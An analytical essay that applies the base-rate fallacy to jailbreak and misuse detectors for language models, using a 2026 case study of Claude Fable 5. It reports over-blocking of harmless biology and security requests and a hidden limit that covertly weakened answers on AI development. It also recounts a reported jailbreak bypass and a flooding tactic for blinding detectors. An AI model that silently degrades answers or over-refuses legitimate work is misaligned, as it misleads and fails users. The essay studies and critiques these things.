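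Axelsson did not expect the problem to ease with time, since faster computers would write more records and the number of attacks probably wouldn't grow as quickly. He also doubted that security staff would tolerate even half of their alarms being false. Nobody had studied how they react to false alarms, but research on operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most would stop trusting the device before then.

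### How close the detectors of the time came

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) gives a longer version of the argument and compares the target with three sets of published tests. In the largest, Lincoln Laboratory tested signature detectors for DARPA, the US defense research agency, using simulated network traffic. The second set tested six detection methods on records of programs' requests to the operating system, mostly from machines in everyday use. The third tested two anomaly detectors.

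Both anomaly detectors, and some of the DARPA entrants, had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. Axelsson estimates that for the weaker systems, between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would have been real. The best DARPA entrant and two of the methods in the second set came close to the target. In 1999 he doubted that even detectors with fixed rules could meet it. By 2000 he had softened this view, and wrote that proving detectors could not meet the target would take as much work as proving they could.

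Axelsson had good reason to distrust the best results. The DARPA testers used new attacks in the final evaluation, and detection rates fell sharply on them, but false alarms did not rise. He suspected that the harmless traffic had stayed much the same. If so, a detector could learn what was normal in the simulation and raise many more false alarms on a real network. He couldn't check because US export restrictions prevented him from getting the data.

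Jailbreak detectors have since shown the weakness he suspected. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that read a model's internals. They first set each threshold to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a curated collection, then ran the detectors on prompts from real users. One detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts in one collection of real traffic, depending on the model it guarded. When the researchers reset the thresholds on real traffic to allow only 1% false alarms, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks, averaged over twelve families of published jailbreaks. A detector's false alarm rate therefore depends on its traffic, and an operator can't assume that a laboratory figure will hold in use.

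Very low false alarm rates also take many test cases to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 harmless cases with no false alarms. A clean result on 500 cases would show only that the rate is below about 0.6%.

### Records, sessions and users

Axelsson concedes that his base rate is subjective, since nobody had measured it. If the site had 20 attempted intrusions a day instead of two, a false alarm rate ten times higher would give the same precision. He also treats all intrusions as equally easy to detect, though some are harder to detect than others.

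A subtler criticism is that the base rate depends on what counts as one case. Axelsson admits that he "somewhat skirted the issue" by fixing the unit at 10 records. Counting sessions instead would raise the base rate without improving precision. Suppose 25 users each log in once a day and two of the sessions contain an intrusion. The base rate rises from 1 in 50,000 to 8%, but each session contains about 4,000 events. A detector that wrongly flags one event in 100,000 then has about a 4% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless session, so the site still gets about one false alarm a day and precision is still roughly two-thirds.

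A larger unit helps only if the detector uses the extra material to judge better, as when an operator adds up flags on one account. Readers also need to know the unit to compare two false alarm rates. A rate of 1% per session is reasonable, but 1% per event would set off a false alarm in nearly every session at this site.

Detectors that judge whole sessions can still have low precision. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors that look for hijacking by prompt injection in agents, which are language models that use tools such as e-mail. One detector scores a random hijacked session above a random harmless one about 88% of the time. But if 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be only 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one.

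On a test set that was half attacks, the same detector would have a precision of about 80%. Attacks or other anomalies also made up a large share of the test cases in the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, from 16% to 86%, and no evaluation varied the share. Precision also depends on how many of the harmless sessions resemble attacks. When the researchers changed only that number, precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%.

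### The same sum for a language model

If 100 of a service's 10 million exchanges are harmful, the base rate is 1 in 100,000, half of Axelsson's. A detector that catches 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones would flag 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones. Its precision would be 95 out of 5,095, or 1.9%. The 95% is the share that Anthropic's second set of classifiers caught in an automated test, and the 0.05% is the share of all traffic that Anthropic's production cascade refused.

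The figure of 100 is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Harmful exchanges in 10 million | Base rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.5 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 950 | 5,000 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 4,995 | 66% |
| 800,000 | 8% | 760,000 | 4,600 | 99.4% |

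The last row uses the base rate from *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict another model's misbehavior. *PreAct-Bench* treats 8% as a realistic rate, using malicious user queries as a stand-in for bad behavior by models. That rate is 8,000 times the one in the second row, partly because many more requests are malicious in a broad sense than would help someone build a weapon.

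With 100 harmful exchanges, raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would increase precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Halving the false alarm rate would increase it to 3.7%. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless exchanges, almost exactly the standard Axelsson set for a few dozen workstations.

Some publicly available detectors fall much further short. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested two small classifiers built to catch prompt injection. One had a false alarm rate of 4.2%, or 420,000 false flags here, and missed most of the attacks. The other caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), which is aimed at deployment, measures detection at lower false alarm rates, such as 0.1%, because harmless prompts so outnumber jailbreaks that small reductions in the rate save providers a lot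 of work. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 false flags here.

Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate includes correct refusals, so it also limits how common harmful exchanges can be. If 10,000 in 10 million exchanges were harmful, and the detector caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 0.05% of the rest, it would flag about 0.14% of traffic, nearly three times what Anthropic observed. At that catch rate, a 0.05% refusal rate means that at most about 5,300 of the 10 million exchanges could be harmful, and at that maximum every refusal would be correct. The published rate is therefore consistent with any precision from almost zero to 100%.

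### What a cascade changes

In a cascade, harmful exchanges make up a larger share of the traffic that reaches the second stage. The first-stage probe in Anthropic's production system escalated about 5.5% of traffic, which would be 550,000 of the 10 million exchanges. If those include 98 of the 100 harmful ones, the base rate at the second stage is about 1 in 5,600 instead of 1 in 100,000. It rises about 18 times, which is the share of harmful exchanges escalated (0.98) divided by the share of all traffic escalated (0.055).

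Whether precision improves by a similar factor depends on how often the two stages flag the same harmless exchanges. Suppose the second stage would flag 97% of harmful exchanges and 0.1% of harmless ones if it read all the traffic. If the two stages make their errors independently, the second still flags 0.1% of the harmless exchanges it receives, but it receives far fewer of them and so raises far fewer false alarms. If instead the first stage flags every harmless exchange that the second would flag, all 10,000 of those exchanges reach the second stage, and the cascade removes none of its false alarms.

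| Arrangement | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second stage reads everything | 97 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Cascade, independent errors | 95 | 550 | 15% |
| Cascade, complete overlap of false alarms | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

With complete overlap, the base rate at the second stage is still 18 times higher, but so is its false alarm rate on the traffic it receives, so the two changes cancel out.

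Production figures from Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the false alarms of a real cascade's stages are closer to overlapping than to being independent. Their single exchange classifier refused 0.038% of traffic, and their first cascade refused 0.036%, although its first stage passed on only about a tenth of exchanges. In both systems, they had set the deciding classifier so that on its own it would flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. If the stages' false alarms had been independent, the cascade should have refused far less traffic, unless most of the refusals were correct. The comparison is rough because the cascade's deciding classifier was also a newer model.

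The two stages' false alarms may well overlap, because the researchers trained both to recognize the same forbidden topics, and a toxicologist's question would probably trigger both. The cascade still saves a great deal of computation, but an operator can't count on it to make flags much more trustworthy.

### Alarms for people and automatic refusals

A precision of 2% would be unworkable if a person had to review every flag. At five minutes each, reviewing 5,095 flags would take about 425 hours, or an eight-hour day for 53 people, to find 95 harmful exchanges. The larger danger is that reviewers would stop paying attention. After dozens of harmless cases in a row, a tired reviewer may dismiss a harmful one. Axelsson cites old advice to burglars to get past an electronic alarm during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms and more likely to ignore a real one.

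Automatic refusal doesn't depend on a human reviewer who could tire, so the system refuses the 95th harmful exchange as reliably as the first, however many harmless ones it refused in between. Users notice the false alarm rate, which here is one wrong refusal in 2,000 harmless exchanges. The interruption can also be mild, as when Anthropic has a less capable model answer in place of Claude Fable 5. Whether stopping one harmful exchange justifies 53 such interruptions depends on how much harm it prevents and how much the interruptions disrupt users, which can't be determined from precision alone.

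False flags are no longer tolerable once a flag has consequences beyond the exchange. If the company closed an account after a single flag, it could shut out about 53 innocent users for every guilty one. Reporting users to the police would be worse. A detector that is accurate enough to justify refusing an answer can therefore be far too inaccurate, at the same threshold, to justify accusing anyone.

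Adding automated stages can make human review practical. Suppose a slower model rereads the 5,095 flagged exchanges and passes on 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would receive about 90 harmful exchanges and 50 harmless ones, a precision of 64%. But the slower model would have to achieve that 1% rate on harmless exchanges that the first detector had wrongly flagged, and these are probably the hardest to clear.

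### How common serious misuse is

All these results depend on a base rate that no AI company has published for its public traffic. The closest evidence comes from a mistake that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

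Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had written there, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use.

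At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, those 133 million exchanges would have included about 1,330 harmful ones. The rate among contractors was therefore probably far lower than in the example, unless Sonnet 5 missed most of the misuse. But contractors are paid to do assigned work, so they may behave differently from the public. The number of exchanges also overstates the strength of the evidence, because one attacker may account for hundreds of them. Finding no attackers among 50,000 people is still compatible with a rate of about one in 17,000. The red-teaming transcripts also leave some doubt, because a malicious person could probably have been hired as a red-teamer, according to the risk report, and finding nothing harmful in a sample of 30 transcripts doesn't rule out 30 or so harmful ones among the 348 that nobody read.

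Other published figures are counts of cases or accounts, without the total traffic needed to calculate a rate. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that hundreds of users had asked about these weapons since summer 2025. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes how attackers used Claude. Its data cover 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations in seven areas, including biological misuse, but Anthropic chose them as its most notable cases and says they "aren't typical misuse".

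Total bans are also a poor guide to how common serious misuse is. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous half-year (Anthropic, 2026). Serious misuse is unlikely to have grown that much in six months. The totals cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, and they rise whenever enforcement becomes stricter.

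Without a base rate for misuse, outsiders can't tell whether a typical refusal stops an attacker or interrupts a student. They also can't tell whether a company would gain more from catching the last 5% of harmful exchanges or from halving its false alarms. One rate may not be enough, since in the example a single automated attack that sent 10,000 requests in a day would raise that day's base rate a hundredfold.

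A company could estimate its detector's precision by having experts review a random sample of flags from its logs. Among 500 flags, they would find about 10 harmful exchanges if precision were 2%, and about 80 if it were 16%. Random sampling is impractical for estimating how many harmful exchanges the detector misses. If it missed five in 10 million, reviewers would have to read about two million unflagged exchanges to find one.

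## What false alarms cost and who pays for them

By reviewing 500 flags, a company can estimate what share of its detector's flags are correct, but it can't determine whether that share is high enough. A precision of 2% may be acceptable if the detector stops attacks that could kill thousands of people, but far too low if it stops pranks. To choose a threshold, an operator has to weigh the harm from false alarms against the harm from missed attacks.

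### Where the costs put the threshold

Suppose that, given everything the detector can read, a request has a probability p of being harmful. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, where F is the cost of one false alarm. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × M, where M is the cost of one miss. Blocking is cheaper when

p / (1 − p) > F / M

The left side is the odds that the request is harmful. Bayes' rule splits these odds into two factors: the odds before anyone reads the request, which depend only on the base rate, and an evidence ratio. The evidence ratio is how many times more often harmful requests get a given score than harmless ones do. If one harmful request in 10 gets that score and one harmless request in 1,000 does, the ratio is 100. Rearranging gives the operator's rule, which is to block when

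evidence ratio > (F / M) × (harmless share of traffic / harmful share of traffic)

At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the second fraction is about 100,000. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the evidence ratio only has to exceed 0.1, so the detector should block even some requests that look more harmless than harmful. If a miss is only a thousand times as bad, the detector should block only when the evidence favors harm by more than 100 to 1.

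| Base rate | Ratio needed if a miss costs 1,000 false alarms | If it costs 100,000 | If it costs 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |

Both costs are hard to estimate. M is the average cost of a miss, and most missed requests lead to nothing. If one missed answer in a million made possible an attack that did $10 billion of damage, each miss would cost $10,000 on average. That is a million times the cost of a false alarm for a student who loses a cent's worth of time, but only a thousand times the cost for a toxicologist who loses $10 of working time. If the two belong to groups with the same base rate, the same score could justify blocking the student but not the toxicologist. M counts only the extra harm the answer makes possible, so it is smaller if the attacker could easily get the same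 answer elsewhere.

An operator can lower F by making the interruption milder. If a blocked user instead gets a weaker model's answer that is 90% as useful, the false alarm does a tenth as much harm as a refusal, and the operator needs only a tenth as much evidence to act. This is the economic case for the fallback Anthropic uses with Claude Fable 5.

Low precision doesn't prove that a threshold is wrong. With 53 false flags for every true one, as in the earlier example of a language model service, blocking still does more good than harm on average if a miss is more than 53 times as harmful as a false alarm. Even then, the threshold may be too low, because requests that barely reach it are less likely to be harmful than the typical flagged request, and blocking them may do more harm than good.

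### What false alarms did to security analysts

The rule assumes that every false alarm does the same amount of harm. This fails when people have to check the alarms, because checking false ones leaves less time for real ones. Imagine a team that can check 200 alarms a day. Its detector raises 1,000 a day, two of them real, and the team checks 200 at random, so it finds an average of 0.4 real attacks a day. A less sensitive detector that raised only 200 alarms and caught three-quarters of those attacks would let the same team find 1.5. Lowering the detector's threshold would therefore make the whole system miss more attacks. Alarm fatigue, the loss of attention from checking one harmless alarm after another, makes the result worse.

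*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centers, where analysts monitor an organization's alarms, and interviewed 21. Those surveyed confirmed that their tools raised many false alarms, which they had to check by hand. But the interviews showed that most of these were "benign triggers", meaning that the tool had correctly detected the activity its rule described, and the activity had a legitimate explanation in that organization. For example, an administrator testing the company's own defenses can look exactly like an intruder.

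A virologist's question that sets off a biology classifier is the same kind of alarm. But an analyst can call the administrator, or may already know about the test. A classifier usually has only the conversation as evidence, so it can't clear the virologist in the same way.

False alarms are still a problem for security teams. In *State of Security 2025*, Splunk's survey of about 2,000 security leaders, 59% said they had too many alerts and 55% said they had too many false positives. Splunk sells software for managing alerts, so it benefits from such findings, and the survey measured opinions rather than error rates.

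The best-known case of an ignored alarm is the theft of about 40 million payment card numbers from the US retailer Target in late 2013. Riley, Elgin and colleagues (2014), in *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers*, reported that Target's malware detection software raised alerts on November 30, while the thieves were installing software to move the card numbers out. Monitoring staff in Bangalore passed the alerts to the security team in Minneapolis, which did not act on them. Target learned of the theft from federal investigators about two weeks later.

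Target said afterward that its team had evaluated the activity and decided it didn't need immediate follow-up, and that the company logged a vast number of technical events every week. A team might behave this way after many alerts that came to nothing, though this doesn't prove that fatigue was the cause. The software could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had switched that function off. Automatic deletion would probably have stopped this theft, but it would also sometimes delete a legitimate program.

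Attackers can also cause alarm fatigue on purpose. Scarfone and Mell's NIST guide describes "blinding", in which an attacker sends traffic designed to set off many alerts in a short time and carries out the real attack at the same time. The attacker hopes that the system will fail or that nobody will notice the alert for the real attack. Flooding is less effective against automatic refusals than against the people who review flagged accounts, although flooding reviewers from only a few accounts also draws attention to those accounts.

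### Fable 5's wide margin

Anthropic's handling of Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 is the best-documented case of a company accepting false alarms from jailbreak detectors on a large scale. Anthropic released the model on June 9 alongside Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for approved partners. In the month before, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards, but it still relied on a much wider safety margin than in earlier launches.

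The margin was widest in biology. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable 5 passed almost all biology questions to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it made the change because it was worried about well-funded groups seeking help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models were better than specialized models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

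A hypothetical example shows how such a broad block could make sense. Suppose 5% of harmless requests and all requests about biological weapons concern biology. The subject alone then gives an evidence ratio of 20. If 1 in 100,000 requests is about biological weapons, blocking all biology is worthwhile when a miss does more than 5,000 times as much harm as a fallback, which is plausible for a weapon that could kill many people.

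But the subject of a request is crude evidence of whether it is harmful. Suppose questions about a user's own blood test make up 1% of harmless requests and only one harmful request in 10,000. Their evidence ratio is 0.01, and blocking them is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 10 million times as much harm as a fallback. A classifier that recognizes only the subject can't distinguish these questions from requests to design a virus. Anthropic knew that its classifier was too broad, but says that waiting for a better one would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. Since the fallback was its next most capable model, blocked biology users could still get answers about as good as those available the day before the launch.

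Users still noticed the blocks. If 5% of sessions trigger a fallback, every user might be interrupted once in 20 sessions, or a biologist might be interrupted constantly. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the over-blocking became a running joke, and that some users said harmless requests had stopped their sessions partway through a task. A user interrupted this way loses more than the difference in quality between two models. Security workers complained that they couldn't get help with basic defensive tasks. Even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

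### A limit that users could not see

Fable 5 also had the hidden limit on answers about developing frontier language models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company didn't want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky models with weaker safeguards. The classifiers targeted work such as designing specialized chips or systems for training very large models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the original wording, which listed changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations and lightly retraining the model as ways to make answers less useful. Anthropic expected the limit to affect traffic from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

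In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's reasons for hiding the limit. People can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, so Anthropic could release the model quickly with very few false positives.

But hiding a safeguard makes each false alarm more harmful. A user who sees a fallback can rephrase the request, try another model or apply for wider access, while one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on it or spend days looking for a mistake in their own work. F is therefore larger, and under the cost rule the operator needs stronger evidence before acting. Honest users also can't report false alarms they don't know about, so the company loses a way to find its mistakes. Hiding only which detector caused a refusal, as McKenzie and colleagues recommend,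 has neither drawback, because the user still knows that the system refused.

Most of the critics objected to the secrecy, the restriction itself or both. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way, according to Goldman. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, said that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for the research it was denying to others, an objection that would still apply if the limit were visible.

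Anthropic backed down within about a day. Flagged requests about frontier model development would now fall back openly to Opus 4.8, and developers who use the model through their own software would receive a reason. The company warned that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers.

### The Amazon report and the order of June 12

During this argument, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that the cyber abilities of other companies' leading models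 were a concern.

The next day, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived shortly after 5 p.m. It required a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, and the order covered its own foreign employees, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

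The government's concern was broader than one technique. A Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), says Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly gave the administration's account, which Tom's Hardware reports in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past the barrier between Fable 5 and the cyber abilities of Mythos, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government acted reluctantly. IAPP reports that a senior official told Politico the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

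Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious the bypass was. The company had seen it reveal a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one before the launch. Anthropic had aimed to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive and to catch the rest through monitoring, and had never promised perfect resistance. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading company could release anything. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

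The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to help. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no technical details and that Anthropic never refused a fix. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Both accounts could be partly true. The eventual fix took about two weeks, so with a 90-minute deadline Anthropic could hardly have done anything except withdraw the model or decline.

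Most of the outside security researchers who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, read the Amazon paper after Anthropic sent it to her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says that Fable 5 refused an openly security-related request and agreed only to ordinary defensive work, the kind programmers need when they fix code and test the fix. She argues that removing this ability would make the model worse at defending software.

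More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led the organizers. The letter describes Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accepts that export limits on AI may sometimes be justified, but he told CyberScoop that such decisions need clear rules and consistent standards (*Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). He also questioned whether hostility toward Anthropic had influenced this decision.

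In terms of the cost rule, nobody denied that the classifiers had missed something, and the dispute was mainly about M, the harm from a miss. Anthropic and its supporters thought the harm was almost zero, because an attacker could get the same help from models that were still on sale. The administration thought it could be enormous, because it believed the bypass gave access to everything Mythos could do. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. The available technical evidence doesn't support that description. According to Anthropic, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report, and Moussouris's reading of the paper supports the same conclusion.

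The government may have had other reasons. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that, before Fable 5 came out, the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency controls after Anthropic gave access to Mythos to a foreign telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler also said that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and hadn't needed to. If the worry was mainly about who had access to Mythos, the order is weak evidence of how the government would treat a similar jailbreak in another company's model.

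Whatever the motive behind it, the order worked like a detector that flags every request. It stopped all legitimate use of the two models along with any misuse. An official who has only hours to judge a possible threat may reasonably prefer a false alarm to a miss. That argument is weaker once a suspension continues after experts have examined the evidence, and this one lasted more than two weeks.

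### The new classifier and the August update

The government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted all the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick's letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. Bove reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release and to assign research teams to the government's priorities.

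The classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Moussouris had predicted that a fix would hurt defenders. Anthropic's own account supports this but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much defenders are affected. If the technique gave attackers nothing new, as Anthropic maintained, then blocking it prevented very little harm while adding false alarms. Accepting more false alarms did help bring the model back, which was worth a great deal to its users and to the company.

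Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler had told Congress that the center was responsible for assessing the risks of leading models. If the center did think the original safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see how the jailbreak alone could justify an order to withdraw the model. But only Anthropic has publicly reported the center's opinion.

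Anthropic narrowed the margin for biology on August 7 with the retrained classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology now usually reached Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 therefore wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

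The 85% figure also suggests how imprecise the launch classifier was. If the new classifier catches everything it should, then under the company's revised rules at most about 15 of every 100 earlier biology fallbacks were correct, and the other 85 interrupted someone unnecessarily. The share of correct fallbacks was higher if the new classifier misses harmful requests that the old one caught.

Anthropic has kept wider margins in some places. It says the safeguards of its next version, Fable 5.1, were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

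### Who bears the cost

An organization that runs an intrusion detection system usually pays for its own false alarms, because it employs the analysts who check them. It also suffers the theft if those analysts miss a real attack. It therefore has reason to care about both false alarms and missed attacks, though it may still choose badly between them, as Target did.

The company that runs a guarded language model sets the threshold, but its users lose time or get weaker answers after a false alarm, and the victims of a missed attack may never have used the model. False alarms hurt the company only when users complain or leave. It might also tolerate too many misses, since strangers bear most of the harm, and an outside penalty can correct that. But a penalty as large as losing its main product can lead a company to set the threshold too low. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're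 Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that every US developer is now under pressure to use oversensitive safeguards so that the government doesn't single it out. In the cost rule, the company would be adding its own possible losses to M, which would lower the threshold even if misuse had become no more harmful.

False alarms also burden some users more than others, especially people whose honest work looks dangerous, such as virologists and software defenders. These are often the people best able to reduce the danger. Large organizations may qualify for Mythos and avoid most of the blocks, but Moussouris points out that most organizations that need security help will never qualify. An attacker who is refused can often turn to an open model with few safeguards, so the same block may hinder a small hospital's security team more than it hinders a criminal.

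Approved access reduces this burden by giving the operator the kind of context analysts use to explain benign triggers. But users have to prove who they are, and someone has to check them. Monitoring also burdens honest customers. For Fable 5, Anthropic at first required businesses to let it keep their data for 30 days, and it admitted that this hurt the company with its customers.

### What would show whether the trade was sound

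To estimate F, Anthropic could take harmless requests that its classifiers had blocked, have both Fable 5 and the fallback model answer them, and ask specialists to compare the answers without knowing which model wrote which. The difference may be trivial for a question about a blood test but could be hours of work for a long programming task. The company could also report how fallbacks are distributed among users.

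M is harder to measure, but researchers can test part of it by checking how much a jailbroken answer adds to what other available models provide, as Anthropic did with the Amazon report. People with no stake in the result could repeat the test. Because of the 30-day record, Anthropic still had nearly all the traffic to Fable 5 when the order arrived three days after the launch. It could have counted how many users had tried the technique and checked what they did with the answers. The case for an immediate shutdown would have been weaker if no one had tried it and stronger if there was evidence of a real attack.

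The useful comparison for the July classifier is between the number of harmless coding requests it flags and the number of harmful ones it stops that the old classifier would have missed, but the 99% figure gives neither number.

Anthropic could test the safety margin with a similar comparison. A narrower classifier would score the same traffic without acting on it, and experts would read a random sample of the exchanges that only the wider classifier blocked. If one in 2,000 proved harmful, the margin would be worth keeping as long as a miss is more than about 2,000 times as bad as a fallback. Showing that a margin is too wide takes much more work. If a miss is a million times as bad as a fallback, reviewers would have to read about three million of these exchanges and find nothing harmful before they could be 95% confident that Anthropic should narrow the margin.

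## Whether different detectors miss the same attacks

Changing a detector's threshold reduces either misses or false alarms but increases the other, so an operator who wants fewer of both may add another detector. The new detector reduces misses only if it catches attacks that the existing one misses. Supporters of layered defenses expect this to happen often, while critics expect attackers to find requests that evade both.

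### Two detectors that err independently

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of harmful requests and flag 1% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If they run in parallel and the system blocks any request that either one flags, a harmful request gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. A harmless request gets through only when neither flags it, so the system wrongly blocks 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99% of harmless requests.

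The same detectors can also form a cascade that blocks a request only if both stages flag it. This cascade catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of harmful requests and misses 19%. It blocks only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of harmless requests.

This cascade saves computation and raises a hundredth as many false alarms as a single detector. But it misses almost twice as many attacks, because an attacker who fools either stage gets through. If the operator doesn't change the final stage's threshold, the cascade can't catch more attacks than that stage would alone, since the first stage can only reduce the number of requests that reach it.

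An operator with so few false alarms has room to lower both thresholds. A fair comparison therefore measures how many attacks each arrangement misses at the same total false alarm rate of 1%. That number depends on how quickly misses fall as false alarms rise. Suppose each detector's scores follow a bell curve for harmless requests and another of the same width, centered higher, for harmful ones. If a detector misses 10% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, the two centers are about 3.6 standard deviations apart.

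| Arrangement, with 1% false alarms in total | False alarm rate of each detector | Miss rate of each detector | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Parallel layers | 0.5% | 15% | 2.3% |
| Cascade, both must flag | 10% | 1% | 2.0% |
| Sum of both scores, one threshold | not used | not used | 0.3% |

Parallel layers and the cascade now perform about equally well, and blending the scores works best. A flag records only whether a score passed a threshold, while a blend also uses how far the score was from the threshold, so two scores that each fall just short can still justify a block together.

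Blending the scores also means that the final stage no longer limits which attacks the system can catch. Anthropic's production cascade gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier a weight of 0.45, so an exchange with a probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −2 would total 0.75. If the threshold for blocking were zero, the system would block this exchange, even though the classifier alone would have let it pass. The classifier still reads only the exchanges that the probe escalates.

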